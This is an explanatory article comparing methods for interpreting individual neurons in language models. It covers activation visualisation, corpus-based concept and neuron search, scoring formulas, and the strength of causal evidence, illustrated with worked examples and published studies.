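# Methods for interpreting individual neurons in language models, compared

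## Neurons, concepts and the six points of comparison

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In doing so, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. Training shapes these values by adjusting the network's weights to improve its predictions, so no engineer decides what each value stands for. Neuron-level interpretation studies these values one at a time, or in small groups, to find out how each relates to the text.

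Knowing what individual neurons do has practical uses. In 2019, Bau and colleagues found neurons that carry verb tense in a translation system and changed their values to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one. Researchers can also find neurons that contribute almost nothing and remove them to make the model smaller.

Researchers use several methods to find such neurons, and not all to answer the same question. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021; journal version November 2022) surveyed these methods and rated each one in a single table. The table is still a good place to start, but its ratings come mostly from work on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and on early transformers such as BERT. Models have changed a good deal since then.

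The main difficulty is that a neuron can carry information that the model never uses. Similarly, a thermometer and a thermostat both track temperature, but only the thermostat turns the heating on. Many of the methods below are good at finding neurons that track a concept, whether or not the model uses that information.

### What counts as a neuron

The survey includes the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA". If each of its eight words is one token, a neuron outputs one number per word, called its activation, as the model processes the sentence. A neuron might, for example, have an activation of 4.1 at "Obama", 3.8 at "Netanyahu" and roughly zero at the other six words. Activations depend on context, so the same neuron could have a different value at "Obama" in another sentence. Over a whole dataset, a neuron's activations form a long vector with one entry per word,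 and most of the methods work on vectors of this kind.

Sajjad and colleagues define a neuron broadly, as the output of a single dimension of any component of the network. In BERT-base, a layer's output has 768 dimensions and an attention head's has 64, and each dimension counts as a neuron.

Recent work usually means something narrower. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind BERT and most current language models, has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which handles each token separately. The feed-forward part expands the vector it receives into a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and compresses the result again. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that matter for rare words, defines a neuron by its place in this computation, which fits into two short equations:

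$$h = \phi(Ax + a), \qquad y = Bh + c$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $h$ the hidden vector and $y$ the result; $A$ and $B$ are weight matrices, $a$ and $c$ are constant offsets, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. The neurons are the entries of $h$. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave this count in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* and automatically generated a description of each neuron.

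Each hidden unit in Llama is the product of two terms, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two directions can mean different things. Choi and colleagues describe the two directions of each neuron separately. In one of their examples, a neuron's activation was lowest on passages about Portland and Puget Sound and highest on phrases such as "east coast".

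Both the broad and the narrow usage of "neuron" occur even for this one model. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3.1-8B with 4,096 neurons per layer over 33 layers, which makes 135,168 in total. According to Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 4,096 is the width of the vector that passes from layer to layer, and the model has 32 layers; the thirty-third is presumably the input to the first. The total of 135,168 is less than a third of the other figure, 458,752, and the two counts have no neurons in common.

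Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units that would preserve Llama 3.1 8B's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" with every other unit of the same kind held at its average value. The sets of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than the sets drawn from the outputs of the feed-forward part. They hypothesize that $\phi$ encourages training to line features up with single hidden units because it acts on each one separately. Nothing comparable happens to the output vector. So a result about BERT's 768 layer outputs may not hold for Llama's hidden units, and the survey's ratings rest mostly on neurons of the older kind.

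### Concepts, and the three tasks

The survey defines a concept, loosely by its own account, as a group of words that share a linguistic property. The Obama sentence contains several concepts: "receives" has the suffix -s, "Obama" and "Netanyahu" are proper nouns and names of persons, "USA" is a geographical name, and "the capital" is a noun phrase. A word belongs to many concepts at once, which makes neurons harder to label. The imagined neuron above fits "person name", but judging from one sentence, it fits "politician" or "person taking part in a meeting" just as well, and only more text can rule these out.

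People also choose the list of concepts. A model may group words in ways that grammarians have no name for, and a researcher who checks neurons only against grammatical categories will miss or mislabel those groupings. Sajjad and colleagues list this as one of the field's open problems.

Researchers study neurons and concepts through three tasks. In neuron search, they choose a concept, such as "person name", and rank all the neurons by how well they match it. In concept search, they choose a neuron and look for which concepts it responds to. In grouping, they search a set of neurons for a subset that behaves alike, without choosing a concept first. They use grouping mainly to study how information is spread across a network and whether many neurons duplicate each other.

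### Polysemantic neurons and neuron groups

All of this would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one concept and each concept had one neuron. Neither holds in general.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for neurons that activate on a compound such as "social security" but not when either word appears with a different partner, and found many that did this almost perfectly. On a much broader body of text, the same neurons also activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The first test was accurate for the text it used, but that text was too narrow to reveal the other triggers. Neurons like these, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are called polysemantic.

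The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. If a layer of $n$ neurons reacts to $m$ features and $m$ is much larger than $n$, then the average neuron must react to more than one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied the effect in small artificial networks, notes that neurons in the first feed-forward layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic, while other layers can mix clean and polysemantic neurons. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, still describe polysemanticity as widespread and report that single-pass explanation methods have difficulty capturing a neuron's several concepts.

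Superposition also explains why groups of neurons matter. Even if every neuron that reacts to "social security" also reacts to other phrases, the model can still distinguish the phrase, because those other phrases differ from neuron to neuron. The combined signal of several such neurons is therefore high for "social security" and low for everything else. Because the information is in the combination, a method that examines neurons one at a time will find several mediocre detectors and may discard them all.

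The number of neurons in a group depends on the concept. According to 2019 work by Dalvi and colleagues, described in the survey, translation models represented articles and names of months in few neurons but spread nouns over many. There are also too many combinations of neurons to test them all. The 768 outputs of one BERT layer form 294,528 pairs, and the hidden units of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or more. Sajjad and colleagues say that the methods they cover largely ignore interaction between neurons.

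Polysemantic neurons cause a different problem for each task. Concept search may return one label for a neuron that responds to five concepts. Neuron search may rank a neuron first for "person name" even though person names account for a small part of what activates it. Grouping has to assign a neuron to one set when it belongs to several.

### The six points, and the survey's ratings

The first thing to establish about any interpretation is its scope. A local interpretation describes a neuron's behaviour on one example, such as a high activation at "Obama" in a particular sentence. A global interpretation describes the neuron's behaviour over a dataset, where a local finding may not hold.

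A method's input and output depend on its task. Some methods take a neuron and return a concept, while others take a concept and return a neuron. Researchers can use one kind to check the results of the other, but not to replace it.

Scalability is whether a method can handle a larger set of neurons. The survey's grades of low, medium and high aren't tied to a number of neurons or hours of work, so a grade can go out of date just because computing gets cheaper.

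Human involvement is the work people put into an interpretation. Causal grounding is the strength of the evidence that links the interpretation to the model's output.

The table below gives the survey's ratings for each method. In visualisation, a person looks at activations laid over text. The survey has two versions of concept search. In one, a person reads the passages where a neuron is most active. In the other, software extracts candidate phrases from those passages and tests them. Neuron search uses co-occurrence counts over a corpus. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, while a Gaussian probe fits bell-shaped distributions to them. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero or another fixed value. Knowledge attribution uses gradients to score how much each neuron contributes when the model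 states a fact.

| Method | Scope | Input | Output | Scalability | Human in the loop | Supervision | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | local | neuron | concept | low | yes | no | no |
| Concept search, read by a person | global | neuron | concept | low | yes | no | no |
| Concept search, automated | global | neuron | concept | high | no | no | no |
| Neuron search | global | concept | neurons | high | no | yes | no |
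| Linear probe | global | concept | neurons | high | no | yes | no |
| Gaussian probe | global | concept | neurons | high | no | yes | no |
| Ablation | both | concept or class | neurons | medium | no | no | yes |
| Knowledge attribution | local | concept or class | neurons | high | no | no | yes |

Each cell in the table is a claim, and later evidence bears on many of them. Even without that evidence, the table has a weakness, because the rows for neuron search and both probes are identical. Neuron search counts co-occurrences while the probes train classifiers, and these methods can rank neurons quite differently, but the seven columns don't help a researcher choose among them.

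The seventh column, supervision, records whether a method needs labelled data. It is related to human involvement because people make the labels. Before a probe can find neurons for "person name", annotators have to mark every name in sentences like the Obama one. Visualisation, by contrast, needs people after the activations are computed. No row in the table has a "yes" under both "supervision" and "human in the loop", so a reader who looked only at the second column could take probing for a fully automatic method.

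A double "no" may also be misleading. Automated concept search gets its candidate phrases from a parser, and parsers are generally trained on sentences annotated by linguists. Ablation has "no" under supervision, but Sajjad and colleagues call it supervised in their text when it is used to find neurons for a particular output class.

### Three strengths of causal evidence

The survey's criterion for the causation column is "Is the interpretation connected with the model's prediction?" Ablation and knowledge attribution get a "yes", and all other methods get a "no". This is a reasonable first cut, and it matches how researchers divided the field at the time. For example, the tutorial planned in *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021) set aside ninety minutes for what neurons encode, sixty for what drives predictions,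 and ten for combining the two.

But the "connected with" criterion is easy to meet, and the two methods that meet it do quite different things. A more useful comparison separates correlation, an estimated effect and a measured effect.

A neuron correlates with a concept when its activation is high if the concept is present and low if it is absent. Visualisation, both kinds of corpus search and probing all yield correlational evidence. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues use a strict version of this criterion, testing whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the proposed concept. They call this the observational mode and distinguish it from an intervention mode, which treats the explanation as a claim that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept. A neuron could pass the observational test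 perfectly and still have no effect on the model's behaviour.

An estimated effect is a forecast of how the output would change if the neuron's value changed. Let $m$ be a number that summarises the output, for instance the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Let $v$ be a neuron's activation, and $\Delta v$ the difference between its activation on the original text and on an altered one, such as "The parents" against "The parent". A simple attribution score is then

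$$\Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The gradient $\partial m/\partial v$ gives the change in $m$ per unit of change in $v$, for a very small change in $v$. Multiplying it by $\Delta v$ gives a forecast of the full change in $m$, assuming the slope stays constant. The forecast would be exact if the output depended linearly on the neuron, but in a real network the relationship is nonlinear, so the forecast can be wrong. The method takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives a score for every neuron. More careful variants average the gradient over several steps or first linearize the nonlinear parts of the network, but their scores are still forecasts.

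A measured effect needs an intervention. The researcher sets the neuron to a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the output with what it was before:

$$m\big(x;\ \mathrm{do}(v = \alpha\, v(x))\big) - m(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input text and "do" marks a value the researcher has set. Setting $\alpha = 0$ turns the neuron off, and setting $\alpha = 2$ doubles its activation. Each intervention takes its own run, so testing every hidden unit of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time would take 458,752 runs for one text. Interventions also take different forms, and testing whether neurons are necessary for an output is different from testing whether they are sufficient.

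Arora and colleagues report all three kinds of evidence for one neuron, neuron 8,079 in layer 23 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model fifty questions of the type "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". The correlational evidence is an automatic description, already written from the neuron's activations, which says it responds to the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals. The estimated effect is its attribution score, the highest in a cluster of neurons that seemed to prompt the model to name a capital. Finally, they intervened on the neuron by multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. In a majority of the questions, this could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

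The different kinds of evidence do not always agree so well. For the Dallas question, the same study selected 257 neurons by attribution score and grouped the 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six clusters. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model named the capital of a different state, as one would expect from the cluster's label. The cluster for the word "state" had six neurons with fitting descriptions and attribution scores above the threshold, but steering it left the top answer unchanged. This is only one question, and the probabilities of less likely answers may have changed. Still, based on the attribution scores alone, one would have expected those six neurons to have a larger effect.

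Measuring a neuron's effect shows that the neuron matters, but not what it represents. If switching a neuron off ruins the answer "Austin", the neuron might carry "Texas", "capital city", or only the word's position in the sentence. The survey notes the same limitation in attribution and recommends pairing it with a corpus search to identify the concept. The three strengths are therefore not quite cumulative. To claim that a model uses the concept "capital city" through a particular neuron, a researcher needs evidence both that the neuron tracks the concept and that changing the neuron changes the output as expected for that concept.

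## Visualisation of activations

The simplest way to find out what a neuron tracks is to look at its activations. A researcher runs some text through the model and records the neuron's activation at every token. Software then colours each token by its activation, for instance blue for positive values, red for negative ones and white for zero. A person reads the coloured text and tries to name what the blue tokens have in common. For the imagined neuron from the previous section, "Obama" and "Netanyahu" in the Obama sentence would be dark blue and the other six words almost white. The reader might label the neuron "person name" and then check whether the label fits more sentences.

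### Cells that follow quotes and line length

The best-known examples come from Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained recurrent networks to predict the next character of a text, using *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and source code from the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They looked inside LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that carries a set of memory cells from one character to the next. At each character $t$, the network updates a cell's value $c$ as follows:

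$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is new content, $f_t$ sets how much of the old value to keep, and $i_t$ sets how much of the new content to add. Both $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. If $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the cell holds its value for a long time, so a single cell could in principle record that a quotation is still open. The researchers coloured each character by $\tanh(c)$, which squeezes the cell's value into the range from −1 to 1.

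Some cells were easy to interpret. One was on only inside quotes. Another started each line at a high value and fell slowly with each character until the next line break. Others turned on inside comments or inside the parentheses after an "if", or rose with the depth of indentation. The quote cell kept its value through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100 and so couldn't directly reinforce keeping the value that long. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

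The paper doesn't give the share of cells that were readable. The figure people quote, about 5%, comes from a blog post Karpathy wrote the same year. The paper's largest single-layer LSTM had 512 cells, so 5% would be about 26 cells. The figure is best taken as a rough impression. Karpathy gave no criterion for a readable cell, and he called his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the network spreads much of its information over many cells.

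There is some evidence that the network uses this kind of information. Line breaks in *War and Peace* come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted them clearly better than a model that could see only the previous 20 characters, so it must have some way of tracking its position in the line. The line-length cell looks well suited to this, but the researchers didn't switch it off to test whether the network relies on it. Other cells might carry the same information, and the network might use those instead.

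### Negation and intensification

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) compared whole vectors instead of following one neuron through a text. They trained sentiment classifiers with 60 hidden dimensions on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has a sentiment label for every phrase in 11,855 sentences. They drew the 60 values of a phrase's final vector as a row of coloured bars, so that a reader could put similar phrases side by side and see which bars changed.

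When a phrase contained an intensifier such as "a lot" or "incredibly", a few bars became stronger. The researchers described the patterns for negation as "not as clear", though some dimensions consistently reversed. They also projected the vectors onto a two-dimensional map, where "not good" landed among the negative words, but "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. The network therefore wasn't simply flipping the sentiment whenever it encountered "not".

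Sajjad and colleagues summarise these plots as the discovery of intensification neurons and neurons that capture negation, which is a stronger claim than the plots support. A dimension that only tracks how positive a phrase is would also rise from "good" to "incredibly good" and reverse from "good" to "not good", without representing intensification or negation. Separating these possibilities would require neutral phrases containing "not", and many more examples.

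*Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022) later tested many adjectives from the same treebank. Intensifiers generally strengthened an adjective's polarity, and "not" generally weakened it. These results support the view that recurrent models handle negation and intensification, but they don't show that a few neurons are responsible, because the polarity scores describe the representation of a whole phrase.

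### Shortlisting, and the bias it causes

Reading every neuron's activations takes too long, so researchers choose which neurons to look at. Sajjad and colleagues list several clues. A high-variance neuron's activation changes a lot from token to token, which gives the reader differences to examine. A saturated neuron's activation is near the limit of its range, where small changes in input barely affect it, so the neuron often behaves like a switch. Researchers skip dead neurons, whose activation is always zero.

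Each of these clues favours some kinds of neuron over others. Take a neuron that has activation $a$ on a share $p$ of tokens and zero on the rest. Its variance is

$$a^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

If a neuron's activation is $a$ on half of all tokens and zero on the rest, its variance is $0.25\,a^2$. If it is on for only one token in a thousand, the variance is about $0.001\,a^2$, or 250 times smaller, even if the neuron picks out its concept perfectly. A shortlist of the highest-variance neurons will therefore tend to include neurons for common features, such as position and punctuation, and miss neurons for rare names. Skipping dead neurons has a similar problem, because a neuron that is silent throughout *War and Peace* might be active on C code.

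Researchers select a second time when they decide what to publish. Karpathy and colleagues give no rule for choosing the cells they show, and *LSTMVis* (2016), which introduced an interactive viewer for recurrent networks, describes these cells as "selected cells". Readers who see only the clean examples can overestimate how common such cells are.

Readable neurons also aren't necessarily the important ones. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025) cites evidence that having interpretable neurons doesn't necessarily make a network more effective. It also uses adversarial examples to re-examine the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues found in a large LSTM, and shows that the representation containing this neuron is particularly sensitive to the end of the text. A reader who had only seen reviews coloured by the neuron's activation could think it measures the whole review's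 sentiment.

### Generating text that activates a neuron

A reader who labels a neuron by looking at its activations on a set of passages can only find patterns that appear in those passages. For example, if the neuron responds to both food and sport but the passages are all about food, the label will be too narrow. One alternative is to generate an input that maximises the neuron's activation.

Generating an input that strongly activates a neuron is fairly easy for images. Starting from any image, software computes how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats. This method, called gradient ascent, doesn't carry over directly to text because a word like "horse" can't be adjusted slightly to raise the activation.

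A language model turns each word into a vector, called an embedding, which software can adjust gradually. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this first in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, but the resulting vectors didn't correspond to words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest real word was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Replacing each vector with its nearest word therefore gave a phrase quite different from the optimised input.

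Next, they optimised a probability for each word in the vocabulary and fed the model the corresponding weighted average of embeddings. This keeps the input tied to real words, but the best average may be a blend, such as 60% "horse" and 40% "motorbike", and the model never saw blends in training. To push the blend towards a single word, they used a method called the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\mathbf{p}^{\text{gbl}} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left[\frac{\log \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{g}}{\tau}\right]$$

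Here $\mathbf{p}$ holds the word probabilities at one position in the phrase, and $\mathbf{g}$ is random noise from a distribution chosen so that picking the word with the highest value is the same as drawing a word at random according to $\mathbf{p}$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how concentrated the result is on one word. Without the noise, a 60/40 blend stays 60/40 at $\tau = 1$ but becomes about 98/2 at $\tau = 0.1$. The software starts with a high temperature, at which gradual adjustment works well, and slowly lowers it until nearly all the weight is on one word.

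Poerner and colleagues applied this to a model trained on 566,435 image captions, with one part that predicted the next word and another that predicted visual features of the scene. For 160 randomly chosen neurons in each part's output layer, the generated five-word phrases produced significantly higher activations than the best phrases from the captions. Phrases generated for the visual part, unlike those for the word-prediction part, rarely contained function words such as "a" or "in", which suggests that the visual part ignores them. A person reading real captions could easily think these words mattered, because captions are full of them.

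Their best-known example is a neuron labelled "race". The caption phrase that activated it most was "finish line at a horse" (9.45), which suggests horse racing. The generated phrase "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" activated it more strongly (13.32). (The misspelling "motocycles" comes from the model's vocabulary.) The neuron responded to motorbikes as well as horses, and Sajjad and colleagues describe it as a general "racing" neuron.

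The example is less surprising than it sounds, because this neuron is in the layer that scores possible next words. Its activation is the score for "race", so words about any kind of race would naturally raise it. The comparison also uses only one generated phrase and one caption phrase, and a longer list of captions might have included motorbikes too.

The main weakness of generated phrases is that they are hard to read. For a neuron whose best caption phrase was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", the method produced "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", and a reader has to decide whether "fangs" is part of the concept or noise. Poerner and colleagues assume that a phrase with higher activation represents the neuron better. But the method is built to raise activation, so beating the captions on that measure shows only that the optimisation works. To test whether the phrases help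 people understand the neuron better, researchers could ask people to predict its activations on new text.

### The human cost

Suppose a person needs three minutes to read a neuron's coloured passages and write a label. For the 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, that comes to

$$458{,}752 \times 3\ \text{min} = 1{,}376{,}256\ \text{min} \approx 22{,}900\ \text{hours}$$

At 40 hours a week and 48 weeks a year, one person would need about twelve years. The work would take eight years at two minutes per neuron and twenty at five minutes. Labelling the positive and negative directions separately, as Choi and colleagues do, would double the work. So would having a second person check each label, which seems wise because the labels are so subjective.

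Twelve people could inspect every neuron in a model of this size in a year, although Sajjad and colleagues call it impossible to visualise all the neurons of a modern model. If only 5% of neurons were readable, as in Karpathy's estimate for LSTMs, about 21,800 of the 22,900 hours would go to neurons that nobody could label. The survey's ratings of low scalability and a human in the loop therefore still hold for labelling by hand. Language models can now write the labels instead, but that is a different method with its own errors.

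### Is visualisation local?

Most of the survey's other ratings for visualisation are also right. The method takes a neuron as input and needs no labelled data. The survey lists the output as a concept, although strictly the method outputs coloured text and a person supplies the concept. The rating for scope is more doubtful.

The survey rates visualisation as local, which is true of a single coloured sentence. But the survey also describes the method as identifying a concept "over a set of sentences", and people use it that way. Calling a cell a "quote detection cell", for example, generalises about its behaviour from individual sentences.

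A label can fit every passage a reader checks and still fail on many others. If 20 randomly chosen passages in which a neuron is active all fit its label, up to about 14% of the neuron's active passages could still be about something else, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the reader looks only at the passages with the highest activations, the sample provides little information about the rest. The "social security" neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked almost perfect until the researchers tested them on a broader body of text.

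The survey rates input generation as global, which is odd because Poerner and colleagues show only one short phrase per neuron for each method. The search for that phrase covers the whole vocabulary, but the phrase shows only what activates the neuron most, not how the neuron behaves on ordinary text.

Reading neurons one at a time also hides what groups of them do together. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) therefore introduces a viewer that clusters units and words jointly, so that users can examine groups.

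The survey is correct that coloured activations do not show causation. Li and colleagues also tried colouring by gradient, which estimates how much each dimension of each word's embedding affects the classifier's decision. This comes closer to measuring what the model uses, but it can also mislead. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's gradients highlighted only the second clause. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, so it must have used the first clause.

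### What visualisation is still good for

Visualisation is a good way to generate hypotheses. Researchers don't have to list concepts in advance, so they can notice something unexpected, such as a cell that counts down to the end of a line. They can then use other methods to test the idea, by checking more text or changing the cell's value.

Visualisation is also a quick way to check other methods. When a probe ranks a neuron first for "month names", a person who reads through its activations for a few minutes can find that it is active on every capitalised word. Sajjad and colleagues recommend using another method to narrow the search and then having a person inspect only the top neurons. Inspecting 100 neurons at three minutes each takes five hours.

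Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, has pages for many units in Llama-3.1-8B. One page combines a label written by a language model, "concepts related to scaling and growth", with a dashboard based on 24,576 prompts. The unit on this page is a feature from a sparse autoencoder rather than a neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of units meant to be easier to read. The site also has tools for steering the model and tracing circuits, so users can test the labels they read.

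Even the newer methods involve manual reading. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that circuit tracing, which maps how features feed into one another to produce an output, still takes considerable human labour because people have to label and group the activation patterns.

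## Corpus-based methods

Corpus-based methods use software to search a large body of text, called a corpus, and record how a neuron's activations match what the text contains. In concept search, the software ranks passages in the corpus by a neuron's activation, and a person or program names what the top passages share. In neuron search, the software scores every neuron against a concept the researcher has chosen.

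### Concept search with a human reader

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) introduced a simple version of concept search in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*. They studied a recurrent network trained on image captions, with a word-prediction part and a picture part like those of the caption model in the previous section. They ran a set of captions through the network and stored every unit's activation at every word. For each unit, they read the 20 words with the highest activation, each with the few words before it. The earlier words matter because a recurrent unit's activation depends on everything the network has read so far.

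For one unit in the picture part, the highest-ranked three-word contexts were all about home electronics, such as "cables on it". Some units in the word-prediction part combined topic with grammar. One was most active when a vehicle came before a verb of travel, as in "other cars driving". Five-word contexts revealed longer patterns, such as "a dog sticking his head" and "white cat sticking his head".

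The researchers also plotted some units over whole captions. In a caption about broccoli on a plate with potatoes, one unit's activation was modest at "broccoli", dropped over the next two words, and peaked at "potatoes". All of the unit's top 20 five-word contexts contained more than one food, so it seems to respond to a second food mentioned after the first. Someone who read only the top word of each context would probably have labelled the unit "food".

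The method assumes that high activation indicates importance, as Kádár and colleagues acknowledge. It also uses very little of the data. In a corpus of a million words, the top 20 contexts are 0.002% of the total.

In another comparison, the researchers used the whole range of activations. They sorted each unit's activations into 20 equally full bins and calculated the mutual information between the bins and the text, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The word-prediction part was more strongly associated with grammatical patterns than the picture part was. This method doesn't require anyone to read the text, but it gives only the strength of an association, not a label for the neuron.

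### Replacing the reader with a parser

*Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (Na, Choe and colleagues, 2019) automated the labelling of units in convolutional networks, which scan text through short windows of characters and were trained here to classify or translate texts. For each unit, the software finds the ten training sentences that produce the highest average activation. A parser breaks these sentences into nested phrases, another tool splits words into smaller parts, and every resulting piece becomes a candidate concept. For example, "John hit the balls" gives candidates such as "John", "the balls", "hit the balls", "ball" and "s".

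To choose among the candidates, the software repeats each one until it fills a text of average length, such as "the ball the ball the ball". It runs these texts through the network and keeps the three candidates with the highest average activation. One unit's concepts were "what", "who" and "where", and another's were "sure", "know" and "aware".

Na and colleagues repeat each candidate phrase to make synthetic texts of equal length, which makes the comparison between short and long phrases fairer. They first tried a score that compares how often a phrase appears in the top sentences with how often it appears overall, but this can favor long, rare phrases. If "law" appears in all ten top sentences and in 1,000 sentences of the corpus, its ratio is 1%, while a five-word phrase that appears in one top sentence and nowhere else has a ratio of 100%. They also tried blanking out each candidate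 and measuring the drop in activation, but blanking out "hit the ball" removes more text than blanking out "hit".

To check the results, the researchers defined a unit's selectivity:

$$\mathrm{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_s a_u(s) - \min_s a_u(s)}$$

Here $\mu_+$ is unit $u$'s average activation on texts that contain its concepts, and $\mu_-$ is its average on training sentences that don't. The denominator is the range of the unit's activation $a_u(s)$ over all training sentences $s$. A selectivity near zero means the concepts make little difference to the unit's activation. On every dataset, selectivity was highest for the repeated texts, lower for single instances of a concept and for ordinary sentences containing it, and lowest for random sentences.

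The result for repeated texts is partly circular, because the software chose the concepts for their high activation on those same texts. Sajjad and colleagues point out that these synthetic texts are often ungrammatical, so a unit might be responding to the repetition rather than the concept. The ordinary sentences are better evidence. They scored above random sentences on every dataset, which suggests that the labels apply to normal text, though less strongly than the results for synthetic texts imply.

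The software is also limited to returning pieces of text. The top sentences for one unit had a similar tone but few words in common, and the method gave phrases such as "absolute worst place". A parser can't summarise these as "negative review", as a person could.

### Scoring neurons against a concept

Neuron search requires each word in the corpus to be labeled as belonging to the concept or not. Let $C$ be the set of words that belong, $\hat{C}$ the set of words that don't, and $z(n,w)$ the activation of neuron $n$ at word $w$. Three common scores compare the activations with these labels.

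Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, measured overlap. They count a neuron as "on" when its activation is above a threshold $\delta$, and divide the number of words where it is on *and* the concept is present by the number where at least one of these holds:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(n,C) = \frac{|\{w : z(n,w) > \delta\} \cap C|}{|\{w : z(n,w) > \delta\} \cup C|}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A score of 1 means the neuron is on for all the concept's words and no others.

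Suau and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, avoided a threshold by using average precision. The software sorts all words by activation. At each word that belongs to the concept, it calculates the share of words up to that point that also belong, and then it averages these shares:

$$\mathrm{AP}(n,C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C} \frac{\text{number of words in } C \text{ ranked no lower than } w}{\text{rank of } w}$$

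Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed an even simpler score, which they call Probeless because it involves no trained classifier. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is the difference between two average activations. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, write it as:

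$$R(n,C) = \mu(C) - \mu(\hat{C})$$

The three scores can disagree even on a tiny example. Take "plural noun" as the concept and six words as the corpus:

| Word | Plural noun | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | yes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| dogs | yes | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| trees | yes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| runs | no | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| the | no | 0 | 0.4 |
| blue | no | 0.05 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.45, neuron A is on for "cats" and "dogs" but not "trees", so its overlap with the three plural nouns is 2/3. Neuron B is on for exactly those three words, so its overlap is 1.

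For average precision, A's order is "cats", "dogs", "runs", "trees", "blue", "the". The shares of plural nouns among the words up to and including "cats", "dogs" and "trees" are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average 0.92. B has all the plural nouns at the top, so it again scores 1.

The difference of means gives the opposite ranking. A averages 0.60 on plural nouns and 0.08 on the other words, a difference of 0.52. B averages 0.50 and 0.40, a difference of 0.10.

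B separates the words perfectly but by a small margin, while A has a large margin for two words and gets the third wrong. The disagreement comes mostly from scale. Dividing each difference by the neuron's range, as in Na and colleagues' selectivity, gives 0.57 for A and 1 for B. But it isn't obvious that we should remove the scale. The effect of an activation depends on the weights that later parts of the network apply to it, which none of these scores include, so a difference of 0.10 could matter more than one of 0.52, or much less.

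The overlap score also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, neuron B is never on and its overlap falls from 1 to 0, while A's stays at 0.67. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving each neuron its own threshold. Mu and Andreas, for example, used the value each neuron exceeds on 0.5% of inputs. For neurons that never go below zero, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives zero as a possible threshold.

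### The choice of comparison words

Another problem with the example is that none of the other three words is a singular noun. Neuron B may therefore be tracking nouns in general, which would produce the same three scores. Adding "tree" to the corpus would help distinguish the two explanations.

Published versions of the difference of means differ in which words they compare. Fan and colleagues compare a concept's words with all other words in the corpus. Antverg and Belinkov compare only words that have the attribute, such as plural words with singular ones, and leave out words like "the". Their version is better for finding neurons specific to grammatical number. It also sums the absolute differences over all pairs of labels, so it works for attributes with several values. A neuron that is strongly negative on plural nouns ranks high by their formula but low by the signed formula above.

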